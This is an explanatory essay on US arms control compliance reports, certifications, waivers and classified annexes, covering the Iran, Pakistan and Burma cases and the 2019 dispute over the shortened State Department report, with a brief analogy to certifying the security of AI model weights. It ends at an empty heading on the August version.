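# Arms control compliance reports and certifications to Congress, and what they imply for certifying AI laboratory security

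## What compliance reports and certifications are, and why Congress requires them

United States law requires the executive branch to give Congress compliance reports and certifications on arms control. In the yearly *compliance report*, the State Department judges whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, runs to 51 pages. A *certification* is a narrower, signed statement that a condition set in law holds, and a legal consequence, such as the release of military aid, depends on it. Since the 1980s, Congress has demanded such statements about Soviet and Russian treaty compliance, Pakistan's nuclear program and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

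Congress requires compliance reports and certifications because it has decisions to make and holds little of the evidence. The Senate considers whether to consent to treaties, and both houses fund the agencies that monitor and verify them, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's own research staff. Congress also writes the sanctions laws and the conditions on foreign aid. But most of what the US government knows about another state's missile plants or enrichment facilities comes from satellites and other intelligence systems that executive agencies run, and those agencies guard their sources and methods as closely as the information itself.

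A dispute from February 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, wrote that China had carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had hidden it by "decoupling", which weakens the signal that seismic stations detect. Robert Floyd, head of the organization that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, said it had identified no event that day matching a nuclear test, according to Ynetnews in *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). Both men could be right, since a test muffled well enough might escape the network. Someone without access to the American intelligence cannot settle the matter, and members of Congress can see only the evidence that the executive is willing or obliged to show them.

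A government faces the same problem after testing an AI company's defenses against theft of its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a full account of the weaknesses the government found would help thieves. The government can publish its conclusion without the supporting evidence, but lawmakers, customers and other governments then have to decide how much to trust it.

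### The terms

The U.S. Congress' *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015) shows how a report differs from a certification, because it requires the President to provide both. At least every 180 days, he must send Congress a report on Iran's nuclear program and its compliance, including any delay of more than a week in admitting inspectors. The Congressional Research Service (2015) noted that these reports "trigger no congressional procedures". At least every 90 days, he must also determine whether he can certify that four conditions hold. If he does not certify them, a bill to restore sanctions becomes eligible for fast-track consideration in both houses.

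A *determination* is a finding that an official formally adopts. In the July 2014 compliance report, the State Department used the word "determined" for its finding that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The law requiring the compliance report attaches no penalty to such a finding, but some other laws do. Jeanne Grimmett, an attorney at CRS, described an example in *Nuclear Sanctions* (2001). Section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act requires the President to impose sanctions once he determines that a country other than the recognized nuclear powers has received or detonated a nuclear explosive device. A reader therefore has to check the relevant statute to learn what follows from a determination.

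A *refusal to certify* is the signer's decision not to make the statement, and it does not necessarily mean that the other state broke its obligations. In October 2017, President Trump declined to certify under the Iran Act. His formal reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017), was that he could not call continued sanctions relief "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done in return. Three months earlier, his Secretary of State had certified that Iran was complying.

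A *waiver* is legal authority to set aside a consequence even though the condition for avoiding it has not been met. For example, the President may lift a ban on aid to Pakistan tied to nuclear transfers if he determines that helping Pakistan is in the national interest. The notes to this part of the U.S. Code record that President George H. W. Bush made such a determination on March 28, 1990. A waiver applies only to what its wording covers, so this one did not affect the *Pressler amendment*, the better-known condition in the next subsection, which makes military aid to Pakistan depend on a certification about its nuclear weapons. By the end of 1999, Congress had extended waiver authority to that condition too, according to the Congressional Research Service (1999). A waiver can also require its own certification. Under a neighboring ban in the U.S. Code, the President can release prohibited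 aid only if he "determines and certifies in writing" to Congress during the same fiscal year.

The *classified annex* is the secret part of a report, which cleared members and staff of Congress can read but the public cannot. For instance, when a President submits a nuclear agreement under the Iran Act, the Secretary of State must add an unclassified assessment of how well the United States can verify it and an annex summarizing the relevant classified information. Members who read the annex can use it to test the public text, but they cannot freely explain in public why they doubt a finding.

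### Monitoring, verification and certifying

Each of these statements involves monitoring, verification and certification, which people often conflate in everyday speech. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Edward Ifft defines *monitoring* as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and *verification* as a judgment, made at the political level, on whether a party is meeting it. In *certification*, an official signs for that judgment, and the signature has legal consequences.

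Different offices in Washington collect the evidence on compliance and judge it. The U.S. Department of State (2024) says its arms control bureau leads the work on compliance and relies on factual evidence from the intelligence agencies. For a new treaty, the Foreign Service Journal (2009) explains, the Secretary of State signs a formal assessment of verification, and the Senate will probably also receive a monitoring assessment from the intelligence community. For the Secretary's assessment, the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* section calls for a determination of "the degree to which" the parts of an agreement can be verified, so the Secretary could conclude, for example, that an agreement can be verified well for missile silos but badly for warheads in storage.

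The Iran deal shows how monitoring, verification and certification differ. It capped Iran's stock of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, at 130 metric tons. International inspectors found more than that in February 2016 and again in November, and both times Iran shipped the excess abroad. Measuring the stock was monitoring. Verification meant deciding whether an excess that Iran then corrected was a breach, and whether it was a serious one, which measurements alone couldn't settle. When the Secretary of State certified Iran's compliance in July 2017, he was signing off on a judgment that others had made from the inspectors' measurements.

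Governments can disagree at the middle step even when they share the data. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Pavel Podvig and Amy Woolf (2019) point out that the United States and Russia each analyze the evidence for themselves. The data may be ambiguous, and the treaty may be unclear about which activities it forbids. Compliance assessments are therefore "almost always a matter of judgment", they write, and political considerations sometimes drive them. According to Ifft, arms inspectors are allowed to record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because the final judgment may need information from sources they have never seen.

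Vouching for compliance is also harder than alleging a breach. One clear photograph of a forbidden missile may be enough to show a violation, but to show that there is none, the observer would have to know that nobody missed a site, arrived there on the wrong day or failed to interview the right engineer. Ifft concludes that international bodies may know enough to declare noncompliance but should be careful about certifying compliance. He adds that this caution, taken to extremes, would leave every compliance question open forever. A President faces the same difficulty when he has to certify, on evidence he knows to be incomplete, that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device", or that Iran has taken no covert step that could significantly advance a weapons program.

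### What Congress gains and what the executive gives up

The United States is the only country that formally assesses how others keep their arms control obligations, according to The Foreign Service Journal, and the executive branch would probably not write these assessments if Congress did not require them. Three such requirements became law in 1985: the Pressler amendment on August 8, a duty to report on adherence to arms control agreements on August 16, and a yearly report on Soviet compliance on November 8. Congress had much the same motive a generation later when it required reports on Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran*, a survey of reporting requirements, traces them to members who wanted greater transparency about the nuclear negotiations and about Iran's adherence to any resulting agreement.

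Requiring the compliance report periodically gives Congress a deadline, which the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title sets at April 15. The report can still be late, as in 2014, when the edition containing a finding against Russia was dated July. Since 2015, Congress has required the Director of National Intelligence to send his own assessment by June 15 if the President misses the April deadline. When the report is late, Congress therefore gets an assessment from another office with its own view of the evidence.

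A signed letter to the Speaker of the House also gives Congress someone to hold responsible, because members can question its author when events contradict it. After an anonymous briefing, it can be unclear who said what to whom. And where the law attaches a consequence, Congress does not have to vote again each time to impose it. For example, according to a senator's account in the Congressional Record, President Bush could no longer certify in 1990 that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and as a result 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered could not be delivered.

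Reporting and certification requirements take away the executive's freedom to stay silent, which it had respectable reasons to want. Arms control treaties usually set up commissions where the parties discuss suspicions in private, and Podvig and Woolf credit these bodies with resolving numerous technical disputes. Ifft describes violations of little substance that become important only because Congress or the press takes them up, which forces governments to act when they would rather have settled the matter quietly. A yearly public finding makes quiet settlement harder. A certification requirement goes further, because failing to certify has the same legal effect as refusing to. A President who believes that aid to an ally matters more than an awkward fact about its weapons must sign, stop the aid or ask Congress to change the law. The more serious the consequences of not certifying, the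 stronger his motive to interpret the evidence in a way that lets him sign.

### The three main instruments compared

| Instrument | Period | Signer | Question answered | Consequence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance report | Yearly, by April 15 | President submits; Secretary of State prepares, with the intelligence chief's concurrence | Are the United States and other states keeping arms control agreements and commitments? | No automatic penalty | The unclassified report, without its classified annexes |
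| Pressler amendment | Each fiscal year in which military aid or equipment is to go to Pakistan | President | Does Pakistan lack a nuclear explosive device, and will the proposed aid significantly reduce the risk that it gets one? | No military aid or arms transfers without a certification, apart from listed exceptions | The law requires a written certification to two leaders of Congress and no public explanation |
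| Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act | At least every 90 days, once Congress has had its period to review the agreement | President | Is Iran fully implementing the deal, free of uncured material breaches and of steps toward a weapon, and is sanctions relief proportionate and vital to U.S. security? | Without a certification, a bill restoring sanctions can get fast-track treatment; sanctions do not return by themselves | The law prescribes no public version; the President announced the 2017 refusal in a speech |

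The Pressler entry gives the current law in the U.S. Code. Until Congress narrowed the condition in 1996, it covered assistance in general, not only military assistance.

Both certifications combine questions of fact with forecasts or judgments. Whether Pakistan has a bomb is a question of fact, though it may be hard to establish. Whether American aid will reduce the risk of its getting one is a forecast, which better satellites would not settle. Whether sanctions relief is "proportionate" is a judgment about the deal. A President can therefore refuse to certify on policy grounds even if the facts have not changed, as happened in 2017. He can also let the forecast influence his decision to sign. The public sees only a yes or no, which does not show how much weight he gave each part.

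Of these three instruments, the ones with greater consequences require less public explanation. The compliance report carries no automatic penalty and provides the most explanation. The U.S. Department of State (2023) described it as recounting as much information as possible at the unclassified level, though critics find that this can be very little. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, criticized one edition in an article, *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, whose full title includes the phrase "little evidence". The Pressler amendment could stop a fighter sale, but a President could satisfy it with a letter that gave no reasons.

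Each of these duties also applies only when a particular event triggers it. A Pressler certification is due only in a year when someone proposes military aid for Pakistan, and the 90-day clock on Iran starts only after a President has sent Congress an agreement to review. The second condition became important in June 2026, when President Trump announced a new deal with Iran. The Iran Act has no expiry date and remains law, the Congressional Research Service explained in *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), but if the administration decides that it need not send a deal to Congress, the periodic compliance reports never fall due and Congress cannot use the fast track for restoring sanctions. By July 1 the administration had apparently taken that view of its memorandum with Iran, according to a commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026), which also argues that the immediate sanctions relief it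 granted is inconsistent with the Act.

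## How the annual compliance report is made and what its findings mean

Section 403 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. 2593a) requires the compliance report. Congress has amended the section several times, and PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* reprints its full text with the official notes on each amendment.

### Who writes the report and who has to agree

The President must submit the report by April 15 to six committees, those for foreign affairs, the armed services and intelligence in each house. The Secretary of State prepares it. The Director of National Intelligence must concur, and the Secretary must also consult the heads of the Defense and Energy departments and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's top military officer. (The text still names the "Director of Central Intelligence", but under a later law that title now means the Director of National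 Intelligence.)

Concurrence is much stronger than consultation. If the Director believes that the evidence does not support a finding, he can withhold his agreement, and State then cannot issue a report that meets the law. The Secretary of State must consider the Secretary of Defense's objections but can proceed despite them. Until 1999, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a separate body that State then absorbed, wrote the report and only had to consult the intelligence chief. When State, which conducts diplomacy with the accused states, took over the report, the intelligence chief, the main supplier of evidence, gained a veto.

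Defense got a narrower remedy in December 2014. A provision printed in the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the President if he has "substantial reason to believe" that a foreign activity may breach an arms control treaty and significantly threatens national security. The duty applies when the latest compliance report omits the activity or treats it significantly differently, which makes it harder for State to omit or play down a case that Defense takes seriously.

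Congress has also prescribed the report's contents. State must assess how the United States and other countries keep their agreements. For each agreement with open compliance questions, it must describe the issue and the diplomacy so far, assess any damage to American security and recommend steps to repair it. If State lists a country in two consecutive reports as falling short of its binding nonproliferation commitments to the United States, it must specify in the second what actions would compensate for the violations.

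Two more rules date from 1999. The State Department must identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance, in unclassified form as far as practicable. Any significant question that appeared in a report in 1995 or later must also appear in each annual report until it has been resolved and the executive branch has reported the resolution to Congress in detail. Without the second rule, an administration could drop an awkward question by leaving it out of the next report.

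The report must be unclassified, with classified annexes "as appropriate". At least in those annexes, State must summarize in detail the analysis, conclusions and raw information that the intelligence agencies have supplied on possible noncompliance. A cleared member can then check State's wording against the agencies' wording. State must send the unclassified part to the committees, but nothing in the section requires State to publish it.

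### What happens when April 15 passes without a report

The report was due on January 31 until 2002, when Congress moved the deadline to April 15. Some editions have still come out late. One online library lists the U.S. Department of State's 2010 edition under July 29, and FAS recorded the release of the 2015 edition on June 5, about seven weeks late.

Later in 2015 Congress added the fallback, which requires the Director of National Intelligence to submit his own assessment by June 15 if the President's report is late. This rule replaced a two-year-old requirement that the President brief the committees on the latest report by May 15 each year. The Director does not have to wait for a request from Congress or get anyone's concurrence.

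The Director's assessment, which stands in for the annual compliance report when the deadline is missed, covers only other nations, so Congress can be left with no assessment of American compliance. The Director must report cases in which a country "has behaved inconsistently" with its obligations. This is a description of conduct rather than the legal finding that State makes when it calls something a violation. He does not have to recommend a response. His assessment must be unclassified, but he may add a classified annex and withhold details to protect sources and methods.

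The fallback probably matters most as a threat that discourages State from delaying the report. Suppose State wants to soften a finding and the Director will not agree. Before 2015, State could let the deadline pass and keep negotiating. Now a long delay leads to a separate report by the Director, which State does not edit. The check is limited because the President can dismiss either the Secretary of State or the Director, and the section sets no penalty for missing both dates.

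In 2020 State sent Congress an executive summary on April 15, the deadline, but did not announce until June 23 that it had submitted the full unclassified report, according to its media note, *Submission to Congress of the "Report on Adherence to and Compliance* (2020). A summary probably does not satisfy a law that calls for "detailed" assessments. If it does not, the Director's assessment was due eight days before State's announcement.

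The same question arises for 2026, because by early October neither a 2026 edition nor a fallback assessment appeared to be public. After a technician at a plague research institute in Siberia died on October 2, Outlook India's *Why a Suspected Plague Case at Russia’s Irkutsk Anti-Plague Institute* cited State's April 2025 report for the U.S. view of Russian biological weapons, and CBN's *U.S. Presses Moscow for Answers After Mysterious Death at Russian Pathogen Lab* also relied on a 2025 State Department report. Two news articles are weak evidence that nothing newer exists. State could also have sent the committees an edition that it never posted, but the Congressional Record's list of incoming reports should then show it.

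Two events may have contributed to a delay, though no one has confirmed that either did. State reorganized in July 2025 and merged the bureau that had led work on the report with its nonproliferation bureau. *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026), testimony given to the Senate in March 2026, called the merger long overdue and said the two bureaus had often been at odds. On the intelligence side, two days after the fallback date, The Washington Times' *Threat Status for Wednesday, June 17, 2026* (2026) reported that President Trump was delaying the confirmation hearing of his nominee for Director of National Intelligence. Neither event suspended the legal duty to submit the report.

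### How State grades a case

In the April 2025 edition, the U.S. Department of State briefly describes its method. It first interprets the precise words of the obligation under international law. It then examines what the country did, using intelligence, inspections and other cooperative verification, open sources, diplomatic contacts and the country's own statements. Finally, it compares the country's conduct with the obligation and assigns a finding.

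The finding in each case depends on whether the commitment is legally binding or only political, and on whether the government has reached a determination or still has doubts about the facts or the law. The State Department uses "compliance" and "violation" only for binding agreements, such as treaties, and "adherence" for political commitments.

| Finding | What State has concluded | Kind of commitment | Example from the April 2025 edition |
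|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, or noncompliance | An act or omission is contrary to the obligation | Legally binding | Russia keeps an offensive biological weapons program |
| Compliance concern | The state may not have complied, but factual or legal doubt remains | Legally binding | Chinese military medical institutions research toxins with potential weapons uses |
| Non-adherence | Conduct falls short of the commitment | Political | The Kyrgyz Republic has sent no yearly data on its armed forces since 2014 |
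| Adherence concern | The state may have fallen short, but doubt remains | Political | China and Russia disclose little about activity under their nuclear testing moratoria |

The findings rank cases by how sure the government is, not by how much each case matters. The Kyrgyz Republic participates in the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments under which European and Central Asian states exchange military data. Anyone can establish that its yearly submission did not arrive, so State can make a firm finding. China's toxin research could matter far more to American security, but it gets the weaker grade because it might have a permitted purpose. Congress also asked for an assessment of damage to American security, but the country entries in the public edition have no heading for it. Each entry has four headings, which cover the finding, the conduct, the analysis and the efforts to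 resolve the matter.

State doesn't say how much evidence it needs for a determination. It could have adopted a legal standard such as "more likely than not", or the confidence levels that intelligence analysts attach to their judgments. Without either, two careful officials could read the same evidence and choose different findings from the table.

The method also excludes findings based only on possible future breaches, though State can still discuss such breaches. For example, Russia and North Korea signed a partnership treaty in June 2024 that covers cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. State notes that such cooperation "could implicate" Russia's obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), depending on what the two countries do, but makes no finding against Russia on that ground. The exclusion protects countries from being judged for things they have not done, but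 a reader who looks only at the findings can miss a country that is making legal preparations to violate an agreement.

The report has no grade for full compliance by another country, and most countries get no entry. A missing entry is hard to interpret, because State warns that some findings and concerns may appear only in the secret and top secret annexes. The main text also omits some prominent subjects. The Senate demanded separate reports on certain treaties when it consented to them, so State covers Russia's record under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, in an appended report. Officials can also make more serious accusations outside the report, and this law requires no one's concurrence for a speech. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reported that DiNanno used a speech in Geneva in February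 2026 to accuse China of having tested a nuclear device.

### Iran: no weapon, but a violation

In the NPT entry on Iran, State assessed that Iran "did not manufacture a nuclear weapon in 2024" but also found it in violation of the treaty.

The two judgments concern different articles. Article II forbids a state without nuclear weapons to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, or to seek or receive help in making them. Article III obliges it to accept *safeguards*, which are the accounting rules and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. State found the violation under Article III, and it rests on three failures:

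- The IAEA had found particles of processed uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin, two places that Iran never declared as nuclear sites, and Iran had not adequately explained them.
- About 30 kilograms of natural uranium did not add up in the accounts of experiments that Iran carried out at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000.
- Iran had not given the IAEA early design information for new nuclear facilities. A provision called modified Code 3.1 requires this as soon as a state decides to build. Iran maintains that it has suspended the provision, while the IAEA holds that a state cannot do so on its own.

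All three are failures to supply something Iran owed. State therefore needed to know only that Iran had a duty to explain the particles and that the IAEA had rejected its explanation. It did not need to know what had happened at Turquzabad, where the suspected activity dates from around 2003. Iran disputes the charge and says it has declared all its nuclear material and that no nuclear activity took place at the site. Because the IAEA reports on these matters, a reader without a security clearance can follow much of the case, which is unusual for the compliance report.

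The most alarming facts in the Iran entry did not lead to a finding of violation. In October 2024 Iran held an estimated 182.3 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, not far below the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers prefer. The State Department wrote that Iran had no credible peaceful purpose for its highly enriched uranium, but also that producing enriched uranium does not by itself violate the NPT. The stockpile shortened the time Iran would need to make material for a bomb if its leaders decided to build one, but the report's method excludes possible future breaches.

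The first judgment covers only manufacture, and only in a single calendar year, so it also does not establish that Iran complied with Article II as a whole. State adds that acquiring a weapon or seeking help to make one would be a violation too, but it does not expressly find that Iran did neither.

The same edition gives Iran a different grade under the Biological Weapons Convention. State reports only a compliance concern there, because it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted public health and defensive research from work that the convention forbids. The report therefore gives no single answer on whether Iran complies, and anyone who quotes it has to say which obligation the finding covers.

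### Burma: evidence that does not support a conclusion

In a much shorter finding on Burma, State wrote that the available evidence "does not support a conclusion that Burma violated the NPT in 2024". It added that the United States remains concerned about Burma's lack of transparency on past nuclear work.

The first sentence is weaker than a statement that Burma complied. A government could write it after a thorough search that found nothing, or after hardly looking. The entry suggests that the United States had little information, so the absence of evidence is of little help in judging whether Burma complied. The United States had sharply reduced its dealings with Burma's government after the 2021 military coup. Burma had also not brought into force an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to information and places so that it can look for undeclared activity.

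Iran and Burma both left questions unanswered, but only Iran violated its obligations by doing so. Iran had accepted specific duties to cooperate and to hand over design information, and the IAEA had an open investigation. Burma's secrecy concerned past work, and it had not yet brought into force the agreements that would oblige it to do more about American concerns. A state that accepts fewer duties has fewer to violate, so it can look better in the compliance report than a state that inspectors examine closely.

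The 1999 persistence rule, which keeps open questions in the report, probably explains why Burma has an entry. State reported no new concerns and no new analysis for 2024, but the old question was still unresolved. Congress did not require State to repeat the evidence for open questions, and a reader has to look up the 2011 and 2012 editions, which State cites for the details, to find out what Burma was suspected of.

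### How the United States judges itself

The first part of the report covers American compliance. For 2024, the State Department concluded that the United States continued to comply with all of its arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament obligations.

This judgment does have some support. Review groups in the Defense Department oversee the military's compliance, and agencies conduct a joint review in appropriate cases, including when another country formally raises a concern. For some obligations, there is also outside evidence. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, verified that the United States had destroyed its declared stockpile. The last two American plants finished that work in June and July 2023.

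For other treaties, the State Department gives little more than its conclusion. On the NPT, it wrote that all American activities were consistent with the treaty and that the United States remained committed to good faith efforts toward disarmament. Other members of the treaty judge such efforts less favorably, but the report does not mention the dispute. According to Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (2026), the lack of disarmament diplomacy was at the center of debate before the treaty's 2026 review conference. A month earlier, DiNanno told the Senate that no one could say the United States had failed to make an effort.

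New START is the most revealing case. In 2023 the United States stopped giving Russia the data updates, notifications and missile test data that the treaty required, and stopped facilitating Russian inspections on American territory. The State Department nevertheless found American conduct in 2024 consistent with the treaty, "subject to the lawful countermeasures" that the United States had adopted in response to Russian violations. A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally breach an obligation but that international law permits as a proportionate and reversible response to another state's breach. The argument may well be right, and the United States did keep to the treaty's central limits on weapons. But the finding of American compliance depends on the same government's earlier finding that Russia was in violation and on its judgment that the American response was proportionate.

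The law requires State to list any substantive questions raised about American conduct during the preceding year and any corrective action. The 2025 edition has no such list, only a general statement that when other countries formally raised a "legitimate" concern, the United States reviewed the matter "to confirm" that it had complied. Washington decides which concerns are legitimate, and the wording implies that each review will find compliance. There may have been no substantive questions in 2024, or they may be in an annex, but State could have said which.

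Other governments do make accusations, some of them wild. Russia's Foreign Ministry responded to an earlier edition by accusing the United States of developing a drone to spread infected insects, according to a Russian news item, Rambler's *МИД обвинил США в разработке дрона с чумой* ("Foreign Ministry accuses US of developing plague drone"). The ministry offered no proof there and declared that Russia's own biological work fully complied with the convention, but State has found the opposite. Either government's assessment of its own compliance is weak evidence, because admitting a violation would give other countries a legal claim against it.

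### Is the graded wording evasive?

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, complained in 2012 that the report's graded wording was evasive. The 2025 edition lends the complaint some support. State has reported questions about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention since its 1993 report, and it has addressed Iran's compliance every year since then. The 2025 edition still listed concerns about both countries and made no determination about either, so a grade for unresolved doubt has in effect become permanent. The public text doesn't show whether the agencies still lack evidence after three decades or whether officials would rather not make a charge that they would be expected to act on.

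But if State had to choose between "violation" and "compliant," it would have to claim knowledge it doesn't have. It believes China had an offensive biological weapons program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and it says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the program, as the convention requires. Calling that a violation would overstate the evidence, and calling China compliant would be worse. If State could report only determinations, the public report would have to leave the question out. Readers can also take "violation" seriously only if State doesn't use it for suspicions, and the middle grade gives State another way to report them.

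State does use the stronger word when it considers the evidence sufficient, and the same edition finds Russia and North Korea in violation of the convention. This is only modest evidence that the grades follow the facts, since accusing those two governments had few downsides for Washington by 2025. The longer record is also ambiguous. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, an essay on American findings from 1984 to 2020, describes Moscow's noncompliance as closely tracking the wider security environment, from Cold War tension to relaxation and back to competition. Moscow may have cheated more when relations were bad, but American officials may also have been more willing to report it, and the grades alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

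FAS raised the opposite objection in 2020, that State was assigning blame on little evidence. Firmer wording alone would have made that problem worse. State could partly answer both complaints, without revealing any secrets, by saying for each concern whether the doubt is about facts or law and what would remove it. It already does this in some entries. On Iran's biological research, State explains that it cannot tell permitted work from forbidden work and that complete yearly declarations by Iran might help. But on China's toxin research, it says only that the work has potential weapons applications and raises concern.

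## The 2019 dispute over what the public report left out

In April 2019, the State Department published a compliance report about a quarter as long as the previous year's, with most of the country findings missing. Three House committee chairmen then accused State of keeping unclassified material from the public by placing it in the classified annex. Their complaint was mainly about what State had chosen to publish, so they did not have to show that any published sentence was false. Outsiders can hardly check such choices.

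### The April text

The State Department sent the report to Congress on April 15, the legal deadline. It posted an unclassified version on its website the next day, took it down, and restored it on April 17 without explanation, according to the Reuters article *Dispute Flares Among U.S. Officials Over Iran Arms Control Report* (Landay and Mohammed, 2019). The unclassified version was 12 pages long, compared with 45 in 2018 and 54 in 2017.

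The State Department had replaced most of its usual country entries with short essays on "trends". Five paragraphs headed "Country Concerns" replaced the detailed NPT assessments, and more than half of that passage was about Iran. The public text no longer mentioned Burma, despite the 1999 rule on unresolved questions.

The U.S. Department of State wrote that Iran had kept the archives of its past weapons program and kept many of the program's scientists working together. It said this raised "serious questions" about whether Iran wanted to preserve the option of resuming the work. Its other statements about possible breaches were conditional. New weapons work could violate Article II of the treaty, and undeclared nuclear material, "were any" to exist in Iran, could violate Article III. State offered no evidence of either. Landay and Mohammed pointed out that it also left out the judgments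 of US intelligence agencies and the IAEA that Iran had ended its weapons program in 2003 and had complied with the 2015 nuclear deal.

In the public report, State made no finding on Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty or New START. The INF omission was strange, because State had found Russia in violation in every report since 2014, and in February 2019 the United States had given notice that it would leave the treaty for that reason. A State spokeswoman told Reuters that the US position on the violation "is clear". Because the position was clear, the omission could hardly have hidden the accusation, but the report did not give State's current account of the evidence.

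The three chairmen exaggerated when they later complained that State had made "no substantive mention of Russia". State had accused Russia of using a military nerve agent in an assassination attempt in Salisbury, England, and of failing to meet its obligations under the chemical weapons treaty. It had also criticized Russia's conduct under several agreements on conventional forces in Europe.

### The quarrel inside the State Department

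Five sources told Reuters that intelligence agencies and some State Department officials objected to the report because they thought it slanted the assessments of Iran. The timing added to their suspicion, because the United States had left the nuclear deal the year before and formally designated Iran's Revolutionary Guards a terrorist organization on the day of the report's April deadline. Several sources compared the report to the exaggerated intelligence the Bush administration used to justify invading Iraq in 2003.

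Three of the sources said the text was short because of a disagreement between Yleem Poblete, the assistant secretary whose bureau drafted the report, and her superior, Under Secretary Andrea Thompson. Two of them said Poblete had wanted to include news stories and opinion pieces, whereas the State Department traditionally relies on legal analysis of intelligence reports. A former official said that a draft of the public version had contained classified information, and described "a big food fight within the department over an initially inadequate draft".

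The State Department did not comment on Poblete's role or on the charge of politicization. Its spokeswoman defended the judgment on Iran as the product of "careful assessment of all relevant information". She said a fuller unclassified version would follow once officials had reviewed which parts of the classified report they could release.

These accounts support two explanations. Political appointees may have shaped the text to justify a harder line on Iran, or the draft may have been so poor that State sent Congress whatever it could clear by the deadline. Haste would explain why the report was short and perhaps why it vanished from the website for a day. It explains the choice of content less well, because State wrote new essays instead of publishing whichever country entries were ready, and gave Iran the most attention in the nuclear and missile essays. But a congressional aide overstated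 this focus by telling Reuters that the documents had largely become about Iran, since the sections on biological weapons and conventional arms do not mention it.

Poblete's resignation in May does little to settle the dispute. Weber's *Top U.S. arms control official reportedly quits State Department* relayed a Washington Post report that she had repeatedly clashed with Thompson, including over the April text. Breaking Defense (2019) repeated an unconfirmed rumor that Poblete lost her job because Thompson believed she had "fiddled with the facts". Officials who had worked with her told the outlet that she caused a bigger problem by ignoring normal procedures and going around Thompson to the national security adviser, John Bolton. She could have lost her job for that reason even if nothing had been wrong with the report.

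### The chairmen's letter and the paragraph marks

On May 16, Eliot Engel, Adam Schiff and Adam Smith, the Democratic chairmen of the House committees on foreign affairs, intelligence and the armed services, wrote to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. They argued that the 12-page report was not as detailed as the law required (U.S. Congress, 2019). They said it consisted largely of "hypotheticals or opinion" and cited 18 pages of the 2018 edition that had discussed Russia extensively.

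Their strongest evidence was in a footnote, where they wrote that the classified annex contained "dozens of paragraphs" already marked (U), for unclassified. Many of these resembled passages that State had published in earlier years.

Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, requires agencies to mark which portions of a classified document are classified and which are not. Officials usually label each paragraph, for example (U) for unclassified, (S) for secret or (TS) for top secret. The whole document takes the level of its most sensitive portion, so a (U) paragraph in a top secret annex is kept from the public with the rest, even though the official who marked it judged that it needed no protection.

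Cleared readers could use the marks to check for omissions by looking in the annex for (U) paragraphs that had no counterpart in the 12-page public report. They did not need to know whether the intelligence on Iran was sound, and they could say publicly roughly how many such paragraphs they had found without revealing classified information.

The marks also weakened State's explanation for the delay. In a cover letter on April 15, State had promised a longer version after "full declassification review" of the annex, but paragraphs marked (U) have nothing to declassify. State could have answered that harmless statements sometimes reveal a secret when read together. If classified material really had turned up in the public draft, State could also have said that it no longer trusted its own marks. Either reason would justify checking the paragraphs again, but neither easily explains a wait until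 August.

The chairmen saw no legal basis for submitting several unclassified versions of different lengths. They also suspected that State had violated the executive order, which forbids officials to use classification to "delay the release of information that does not require protection". State usually says in its introduction that the report "recounts as much information as possible". In April it said this only of the longer version still to come, and in August it said it of the text it was publishing. This helped the chairmen's case, because State came close to admitting that the April report held back material it could have released, although the law asks for an unclassified report "to the maximum extent practicable".

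The public could not count the paragraphs and had to rely on three Democratic chairmen who opposed the administration's Iran policy. But cleared Republicans could read the same annex and would have had a reason to expose a false count, so the chairmen's claim deserves more weight than an anonymous complaint of bias.

The test catches only one kind of omission, however. If State had wrongly marked the same paragraphs (S), or had also deleted them from the annex, cleared readers could not have told from the marks. They would have needed the underlying intelligence or earlier drafts.

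The chairmen asked for a briefing by May 23 on which offices had taken part in the drafting, what political appointees had done, how the process differed from 2018 and how other agencies had responded. They also asked for documents showing the factual basis for the State Department's answers. According to a press release from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Schiff, Engel, and Smith Demand Briefing and Documents on Arms Control* (2019), the request was part of wider oversight of the alleged politicization of intelligence on Iran.

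The State Department missed the deadline. In Reuters' *U.S. State Department Misses Deadline To Explain Iran Arms Control Report* (2019), an unnamed US official said the chairmen would be invited to a briefing by State and other government experts, but a congressional aide said no invitation had arrived. It is unclear whether the briefing ever took place. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019), published that October in the Arms Control Association's magazine, mentioned the controversy in Congress but no briefing.

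### What the August version added

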